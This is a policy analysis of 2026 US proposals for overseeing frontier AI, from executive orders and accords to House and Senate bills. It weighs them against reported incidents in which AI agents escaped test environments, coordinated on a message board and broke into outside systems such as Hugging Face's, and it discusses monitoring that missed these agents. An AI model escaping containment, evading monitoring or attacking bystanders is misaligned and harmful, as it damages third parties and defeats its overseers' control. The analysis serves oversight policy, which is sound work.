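
There is less evidence that competition caused the carelessness. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues that safety decisions should not be left to companies with such a strong commercial incentive to move quickly. The incentive is real, but OpenAI mainly blames poor communication between teams and monitoring that did not cover these tests. A company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. The premise would be much stronger if internal messages showed that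 staff wanted to stop the tests and managers refused because of a competitor's schedule.

The breaches provide almost no support for the premise about classified knowledge, because private specialists investigated them without any apparent need for state secrets. That premise still has to depend on tests for weapons.

### Why a check before release would have come too late

Most proposals for federal testing tie it to a model's release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). A 30-day government review before release, even a compulsory one, would not have applied to it.

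Anthropic's models broke into other systems during tests of the kind that developers run to find out what safeguards a model needs. A law that requires more testing before release, without also requiring secure places to do it, would lead to more of the kind of testing that went wrong.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2023. They warned that licensing only the deployment of models might not be enough, since someone could steal a model before its release. Companies also use models internally and try them on small groups before release, and may build some only for their own research. They suggested that a license to develop models could require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

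Checks before release are still useful, although they cannot protect outsiders from a model that is still in the laboratory. OpenAI later found that its agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. A release check can show whether such protections work and whether criminals can get around them.

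### What other rules would have added

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, testified alongside Painter and recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development. At OpenAI, the first message on the agents' board dates from 12 May and the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so an outside evaluator with access to the training records would have had about two months to notice the problem. The evaluator might still have missed it, or might have had the same difficulty as the OpenAI team that saw the behavior, when the warning did not reach the right people. The fourth Anthropic breach is better support for outside evaluation, because the company found it only while preparing records for an outsider to read.

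Continuous evaluation is also expensive for developers without large budgets. If five outside experts monitor a developer all year at $300,000 each, the cost is $1.5 million. That is 0.15% of a $1 billion annual budget but 15% of a $10 million one. This seems a good reason to limit continuous evaluation to frontier developers.

Incident reporting would be much cheaper, but its benefits depend on when the reporting period starts. If a federal law had required companies to report a breach within 15 days of discovering it, the normal period under California's SB 53, OpenAI would easily have met the deadline, since it went public a day after making the connection. Anthropic would also have met it easily for its first three cases, which it made public six days after finding them. Google would have missed it by at least a month. Whether Anthropic would have met it for its fourth case depends on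 the day in August when the company found that case.

The law would therefore have changed Google's behavior most and would have done little about breaches that nobody had found, but it might have helped Hugging Face. Between 16 and 19 July, Hugging Face knew that unidentified agents had attacked it, while OpenAI was still running those agents. An office that received incident reports and knew which companies were running cyberattack tests could have called each company and asked whether the agents were theirs. This could have been done in an afternoon because there are so few frontier laboratories.

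A broader law could also cover near misses, such as agents that reach the internet without permission but harm nobody. It would have covered what OpenAI observed in late May, when there was still time to prevent the attack. But agents misbehave in small ways all the time, and a small developer could spend a lot of effort deciding what to report. Reporting would be more manageable if it covered only agents that had escaped an environment the developer had tried to seal.

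Rules on internal use might have helped the most. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning and flag dangerous behavior, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate in hindsight, but even a few hours' warning could have been enough to stop the test. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. A law could impose the same requirement on its competitors and prevent OpenAI from dropping it when the pressure eases.

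Quarterly summaries of internal use, like those SB 53 requires, could easily have missed the whole episode at OpenAI, because the behavior went from a first message to a major attack in 60 days.

In a letter on Meta's breach, Senator Blunt Rochester calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The containment requirements would do the most to prevent another breach, and they would not burden a start-up that never runs such tests.

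### What UK AISI found

UK AISI's evaluation provides some evidence of what a public tester adds. It found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex, multi-step cyberattacks over long periods. OpenAI cited this result in its first statement about the Hugging Face attack and conceded that the attack implied these abilities also work against real systems. The evaluation gave the public a useful measurement from a body that does not sell the models. But measuring what agents can do does not establish whether they will attack a bystander, and UK AISI had no power to make OpenAI contain its tests.

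On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The model was running without its cyber safeguards, and the test deliberately gave it internet access.

This incident weakens the case for public testing a little, because it shows that government experts can lose control of an agent too. It also shows an advantage of public testers, since UK AISI reported its own embarrassing incident while Google kept quiet about three. One case cannot establish that public bodies are generally more open. CAISI would need secure facilities to test agents this capable safely, and the budget in the House committee's bill would not cover much of the cost.

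### The sceptics' replies

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that AI companies "can self-police". The companies had given him some evidence for this. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first suspected a breach. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It later shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI says the work on its safeguards caused significant costs and delays, and no law required any of it.

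These decisions show that companies will sometimes give up money and time for safety, which counts against the premise about competition. They are weaker evidence that companies can manage without oversight. The pauses came after the harm, and OpenAI had resumed the cybersecurity tests in July, days before the attack. Each company also decides what to pause and when to start again, and outsiders can check very little of this.

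OpenAI doesn't seem to think self-policing is enough either. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules for advanced AI, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. As with its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI's motive is unclear from the request alone. The details of the rules would help clarify it, since rules that apply only to the most capable models would mostly bind OpenAI and its largest competitors.

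Other sceptics worry about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at the September hearing that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents run free. Ernst may well be right, but reporting a breach or monitoring a test does not require a pause.

The objection that outside testing contributed to the breaches is harder to answer. Irregular's test environments were involved in the first three Anthropic cases and in Meta's, and UK AISI was running its own test when Mythos 5 misbehaved. Every additional tester is another place where a powerful model can run with its safeguards off. A law that suddenly required audits by dozens of inexperienced companies could increase the danger. This supports having a few testers with strict security standards, including a well-funded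 public one. But OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment, so keeping all testing in-house would not solve the problem.

The sceptics' strongest argument is that the breaches do not justify duties on small firms. The four companies involved are among the largest in the industry. The Hugging Face attack used thousands of agents and an enormous amount of computing power, which few start-ups could afford. A start-up that adapts an existing model for accountants is not doing anything like that test.

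This may change as the technology spreads. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities, and Anderljung and colleagues observed that developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one or two years. It would be a mistake for Congress to respond by lowering its size thresholds to cover every developer with a capable model, because small companies may need those models to defend themselves. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests, and the company had to use an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

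A better rule would depend on the activity. Any company that runs highly capable agents on cyberattack tests with the agents' safeguards off would have to seal the test environment, monitor them and report any escape. Very few small firms run such tests, and one that did could endanger outsiders just as a large company could.

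## Federal review before release: voluntary and compulsory versions

President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Like several later proposals in Congress, it focuses on the weeks before a model's release. The proposals differ on whether a developer can refuse a review and what happens if the reviewers find something dangerous.

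### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump delayed it because he disliked parts of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders. If that account is right, the industry used its influence to weaken the order.

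The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no threshold of computation or revenue. Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, the order, read literally, would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

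A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The partners get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners used it for two weeks before the public launch, a developer that gave the government the full 30 days would launch 44 days after handing over the model.

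Section 3(c) rules out both compulsory licensing and preclearance, whether for developing a model or releasing it. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to make officials finish a review on time. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer could release the model anyway.

The order does not specify which agency will do the testing. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on the framework. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although EY notes that the department's CAISI had signed access agreements with several leading developers on 5 May. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for the tests unclear. The service adds that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers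 declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. The document is unclassified, according to The Next Web, though the tests and the threshold for coverage are classified. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended briefings.

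Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limited employee access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that people from several parts of the administration will run the reviews.

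The limit on employees' access could burden a large developer that uses its unreleased models in its research. It is also the only reported part of the framework that affects internal use, which the summer's breaches showed to be risky. But it applies only after a developer submits a model, and developers have no reason to submit models they never plan to release.

Most of the largest developers have joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Meta was slower, and in June the White House was still pressing it to take part, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. By 4 August, Meta had attended a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies", according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, which does not name the smaller companies.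 Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Some reviews had already taken place. The government worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September, five weeks after the meeting, that people in the industry still had basic questions about how to approach the government, who would review the models and how to define the covered ones. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

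Some observers doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and R Street's Adam Thierer, quoted by Nolan, sees a "de facto licensing regime". They have a point, because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company improved the models' security. A developer that refused a review would know the government could do the same to it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, so some may treat the review as a normal part of a launch. Still, there is no public case of the government threatening a company for declining a review. Thierer's claim would be much stronger if a developer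 that refused soon faced export controls while a similar developer that cooperated did not.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, relies on the companies to check themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives their reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

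The accord covers more dangers than the June order's cyber tests, and its controls start during training. Applied honestly, they might have caught the agents' message board at OpenAI. But Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and gives auditors no detailed technical standards. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors without government licenses. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promise. That may be difficult, because a company can argue that it kept a promise as general as having "robust" controls.

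After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has taken these steps, but a company could take all of them and still have poor controls.

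The accord costs start-ups nothing today, but two parts of it could hurt them later. The six companies will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. Six very large companies could thus draft a standard that Congress later applied to smaller ones. An independent board committee and a separate internal audit team are normal at a company with thousands of employees but a considerable burden at a laboratory with 80. Congress could avoid most of this problem by requiring only that people who did not build a model check it, and letting smaller developers meet that requirement more simply.

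### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer thought the June order was too weak. In his response, *STATEMENT*, he wrote that a purely voluntary framework would let AI "remain the Wild West". He accepted that good companies would cooperate, as Anthropic had over Mythos, but did not trust that cooperation would always be the norm. The American AI Security Act, his bill with Mike Lawler, would make the review compulsory.

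The Commerce Department would first write regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the NSA the covered model and information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA could extend it only once.

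If the NSA recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before releasing the model. The reported 60-day deadline covers the evaluation, so making the changes would take additional time. If the NSA took all 60 days and the developer then needed another 30 to retrain the model's safeguards, the release would come 90 days after submission, or later if the agency wanted to check the result.

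The developer has the right to release the model if the NSA misses its deadline. Reviewers who were running out of time might therefore send a hasty list of recommendations on the last day to avoid losing control of the release. Requiring them to connect each recommendation to a specific test result would make that harder.

The act would also require a review after any "substantial modification", and the effects of this rule would depend heavily on how the regulations define the phrase. If each of the roughly five frontier laboratories released four covered versions a year and each review took 30 days, the NSA would have one or two reviews under way at a time. If monthly updates counted as substantial, it would have about five, and every laboratory would have a version under review almost permanently. Developers might then put off small security fixes to avoid another wait, which would make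 their models less safe.

It is not yet clear which developers the act would cover. MeriTalk refers to "covered foundation models" and New Jersey 101.5 to the most powerful AI systems, but neither mentions a computing threshold or an exemption for small firms. If the Commerce Department adopted the common threshold of 10^26 operations, almost every start-up would be exempt. If it defined coverage by dangerous abilities, a small company with a specialized biology model might have to wait for review, as OpenAI would. Including that company makes sense for safety, since a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue. Reviewing its model first, quickly and at public expense, would protect the company more fairly than exempting it.

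The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees less than eight weeks before the current Congress ends. Gottheimer will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January, and he could add a definition then.

### Three approaches in the Senate

Senators are working on several alternatives. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft by the majority leader, John Thune, with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text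 and still disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz has said he would like a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Maria Cantwell, who is not part of those talks, published six principles on 7 October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks and report safety incidents. A committee aide suggested that people with national security expertise would test whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private specialists might test whether agents deceive their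 operators or escape. Private specialists investigated the summer's breaches, which fits this division. Cantwell's staff have not decided how to enforce the standards, though they mention civil and criminal penalties.

Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, part of a broader framework he released in July, would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. That ban would need an exception for authorized testing, because start-ups that test other companies' models need tools to attack the models' safeguards, as CAISI did when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

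| | Who tests | Who can block a release | Main open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and framework | Federal officials | Nobody | Which officials do the reviews, and what the key terms mean |
| White House accord | The company and an auditor it chooses | Nobody outside the company | What the auditors must check |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, unless it misses its deadline | Which models the act covers |
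| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Who tests, and how far the blocking power extends |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and private testers | Not settled | Enforcement |
| SAFE AI Act | A process led by NIST | No reported power to block | What follows from a bad result |

The right to go to court is an important protection against a mistaken or politically motivated decision, and nothing similar appears in the published accounts of Gottheimer's bill. But it helps less if a company can't wait for a judgment. Cantwell's continuous testing avoids that problem if it leads to penalties rather than a halt before every release. It would also cover models still inside the laboratory if the law clearly included them. Its cost would be steadier, which would make it easier for a small developer to plan for, though perhaps higher in total.

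The midterms have changed the prospects of all three. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee in January, and Cantwell may replace him. The three negotiators' draft, which has the most detailed blocking power, may therefore have the least time left.

### What a delay costs

A hypothetical entrant with no product on sale that spends $30 million a month on staff and computing would spend $60 million during a 60-day review. If it had raised $500 million, that would be 12% of its money. An established firm under the same review keeps selling its previous model and can pay its staff from the revenue.

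The entrant needs the $60 million in cash while it waits, but it would have paid most of those salaries and computing bills anyway, so the figure is a poor measure of what the review costs. The review also costs the company sales. Suppose its sales would be $5 million in the first month and would grow by $5 million each month until a newer model made its product obsolete a year after the planned launch. Its sales would total $390 million. If the launch were two months late, it would have only ten months of sales, totaling $275 million. The review would then cost it $115 million in sales, because the two lost months would in effect be the last ones, when sales are highest.

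A late launch may cost much less if the product gets a full year on the market whenever it launches. The entrant would then still earn $390 million, only two months later. At a 20% annual cost of capital, the wait would cost it roughly $13 million. The true cost is probably nearer the higher estimate for a general chatbot, because AI models go out of date quickly, and nearer the lower one for a product with loyal customers in a narrow field.

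Established firms lose sales too. If one earned $2 billion a month and its new model would have increased that by 5%, a 60-day review would cost it $200 million. The entrant would lose less money, but its loss would be 29% of its yearly revenue under the less favorable assumption, compared with 0.8% for the established firm. The critics are right that the same delay can hurt a new company far more.

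Few companies are in the entrant's position. It spends $360 million a year and has built a model powerful enough to require review, so it resembles a well-funded challenger much more than a typical start-up. A company just below the threshold would benefit from the rule, since it could launch at once while the leaders waited. The competitive harm falls mainly on new firms that try to enter at the very top of the market, which matter a lot because they are the most likely to displace a leader.

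The reviewers could reduce the harm without giving up the test. If the entrant submitted its model with a month of its own safety work still to do, the same 60-day review would delay release by only 30 days, during which the entrant would spend $30 million. The June framework's preference for launch-ready models makes this harder, although it gives testers a model closer to the one customers will use. A reasonable compromise would be to accept an earlier version and then check only what had changed. The NSA could also review first-time applicants ahead of companies that already have a product on sale.

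Some costs would remain. If the NSA required a month of changes after a 60-day review, the entrant would spend $90 million before its first sale. If it had to fight a blocked release in court for six months, it would spend $180 million during the case, and few investors would fund that. Researchers have measured approval delays for drugs and medical devices, but nobody has yet published waiting times for AI reviews by firm size.

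### Whether voluntary access favors large firms

A small developer that ignores a voluntary framework avoids its costs and delays, but may still be at a disadvantage to companies that take part. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies will learn the details. Three of the largest developers had already commented on the draft, and one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed it. New companies and their investors have to guess what officials mean by "state-of-the-art", which companies in regular contact with them can find out.

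Nolan reports that smaller and open-source laboratories also fear customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Excluding open models from review spares their developers the delay, which helps those trying to catch up, but it may also leave them without a way to offer customers the same reassurance. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Open developers would have a serious complaint if banks and hospitals began to require a federal review in their contracts, but the exclusion would probably be an advantage if buyers kept choosing on price and quality.

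Government contracts could lead to favoritism more directly. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government that reviews the models is thus also a large potential customer. Officials who have spent 30 days testing a company's model will know it better than a rival's, and the company will have learned what those officials care about. The June order also lets developers help choose the trusted partners who receive a model early. A developer could favor its existing customers, and a start-up that competes with one of them would get the model later.

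This account is plausible but so far has little evidence behind it. No review is publicly known to have led to a contract, and companies such as Google and Microsoft were selling to the government long before the framework existed. A fair test would compare the contracts awarded to reviewed and unreviewed developers of similar quality, before and after June 2026. If the reviewed companies' share rose and their models were no better, the critics would have a strong case.

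Taking part also has drawbacks. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which suggests that some cooperate out of caution. Participating companies have to accept limits on their own employees' access and, as the Congressional Research Service warns, may face probing questions about their models' design and training data. Anthropic's size and long relationship with the government's testers did not protect it from export controls in June.

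A compulsory law could remove some of the insiders' advantage, because lawmakers would have to define publicly whom it covers, and it would apply equally to companies that officials had never met. It would also impose delays that small firms can avoid under a voluntary framework. Publishing the framework would be an easier first step. Both Thierer, who distrusts AI regulation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more of it, have criticized the secrecy. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, but that does not justify withholding the name of the office that a new company should contact.

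## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private auditors

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Private auditors would do much of the checking that other proposals give to the NSA or NIST, and developers could release models without waiting for an auditor's approval. Nearly all start-ups would have no duties under the bill. The bill is weaker on who pays the auditors, and its limits on state law would help the largest developers most.

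### Three tiers of developer

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. To enter either of two higher tiers, a company must also meet that tier's tests for both revenue and spending on AI development.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | No test | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
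| AI development spending over 36 months | No test | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this tier | Report on each new model; incident reports | Public safety framework; yearly audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

The dollar figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates. On average, the large tier starts at about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million in spending, and the very large tier at about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. The bill has no test of what a system can do, and it gives no duties to companies that only use other firms' AI tools. Saxena (2026), in the press account *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, incorrectly wrote that the duties depend on a system's abilities and that these companies would have the lightest ones.

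The lowest tier's report on a new model resembles the one California requires. Large developers would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. California lets each company set its own standard, but here a federal official would write minimum requirements, which would make it harder for a company to comply with a vague framework. The framework must also explain how the company uses widely accepted industry practices. The largest developers will have invented most of those practices, so a challenger that uses a different method may have to justify it.

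Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. This auditor would need relevant experience but not a license. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough.

### Three hypothetical firms

Suppose a start-up spends $50,000 adapting an open model. If the original developer used fewer than 10^26 operations to train it, the start-up has no duties. If the original developer used more, the start-up's duties depend on an unclear definition. The bill counts the original training run together with any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This may mean that a developer adds up only its own training runs, or that the start-up inherits the original developer's total, which would make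 it a frontier developer with a legal duty to report incidents. The Commerce Department avoided this problem in its 2024 reporting proposal by counting only the operations in a training run, and Congress could do the same here in one sentence.

A new laboratory that has trained one model above the threshold and spent $400 million over three years would be in the lowest tier. Even if it spent $5 billion, it would stay there until its revenue over 36 months passed $50 million. California's law has a similar gap for rich laboratories with no sales, but the federal gap would close much sooner, because California's heavier duties start only when annual revenue passes $500 million.

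A firm with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over 36 months would fall in the very large tier and have every duty in the bill. Reading the thresholds as annual figures would put it one tier too low, because it averages only $2 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending a year.

The definition of an affiliate also needs revision. Read literally, it covers only companies that control each other "through an intermediary", which leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A rich company might try to build its models in a subsidiary with few sales and claim the lightest duties. A court might well reject that reading, but if the tactic worked, a small laboratory would be right to complain.

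### What changed after the June draft

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue.

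The new tests move some companies into a higher tier and others into a lower one. A laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue and $600 million in annual AI spending would have been below the June threshold but is a large developer in the July bill. A retailer with billions in revenue that trained a single frontier model for $200 million would have been above the June threshold but is now in the lowest tier. This is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating by research spending, and it seems an improvement, since the laboratory is much more likely than the retailer to build something dangerous. But the bill also reaches further down among the companies trying to catch the leaders.

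Under the draft, CAISI's director would have licensed the auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office places the center and the definitions for the frontier rules under the same heading. The July bill does not mention CAISI and gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the rules and receive the incident reports. This would keep the government's testers separate from its regulator, but the bill does not connect the two offices, so the Under Secretary could license auditors without asking CAISI whether their methods work. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require a Senate vote.

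The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending every two years, and could raise but not lower them. This partly addresses the worry that cheaper computing will bring small firms under the rules by the 2030s, but only if officials use the power. If a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

The June draft also included protections for employees who report wrongdoing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has none, although it would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially.

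### Incident reports and penalties

A frontier developer of any size would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. The term covers theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

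OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would probably count as a loss of control, but the bill doesn't define that phrase. Google could have argued that its three breaches did not count, because its model stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems. A 72-hour deadline does little if companies can decide which incidents it covers. The bill also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, who may not have noticed the intrusion.

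Still, the FRONTIER Act fits last summer's events better than Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced on the same day. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. For both reasons, it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

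The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for reporting failures is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. The maximum is the same for Google and a laboratory with 80 employees, so small developers would depend on judges to set proportionate penalties. The federal attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

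### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

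The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too immediate. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to 10 years in prison.

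Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could hear only constitutional objections. A developer that spent $30 million a month could therefore spend $45 million while it waited. The official who issued the order being appealed, or someone that official chose, would hear the appeal. The rule is harsh for a company with one product, but a court could take months to decide, which would be too slow to stop an attack expected the next week.

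Start-ups that rent a model from a large developer could also lose their service overnight. An order can apply to only some uses or customers, so the Secretary could exempt a company that uses the model to sort invoices. The bill does not require the Secretary to consider these customers, but it should.

The bill also protects developers by making these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have challenged the export controls on its models in court, provided the Commerce Department had imposed them mainly because of such a risk. Officials might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason for a restriction.

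### How the auditors would be licensed, paid and kept independent

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the theory behind this kind of auditor. Like R Street, the paper is distrustful of a central regulator. The government would license private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Private bodies can pay specialists better than an agency can and change their methods faster, and the government keeps control because it can revoke their licenses.

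The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to take part and give the legal protection to the auditor. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. This would help new auditors get started, because a single lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt a small firm. But it would also remove one reason for auditors to be careful, leaving the license as the main check on their work.

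To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified fell short, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception would give auditors a good reason to record what they find, but it might also encourage them to make long lists of trivial recommendations to protect themselves from blame.

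At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad result. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. It would also assess models that the developer uses only internally, which would have included the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. If the Under Secretary doubted a finding, the office could order another assessment.

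Auditors would apply an odd standard, under which a developer passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risks. A specialist in cyberattacks can help assess the risks, but has no particular skill at estimating what a model will do for medicine or economic growth. Two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

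The bill has few rules about money. For the yearly audit of large developers, it forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. The section on IVOs has no such rules, though IVOs have the more important job. It only requires the developer to "retain" an IVO, which suggests that the developer would choose and pay it. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing IVOs' funding sources, and those rules could include the same ban on payment that depends on the result.

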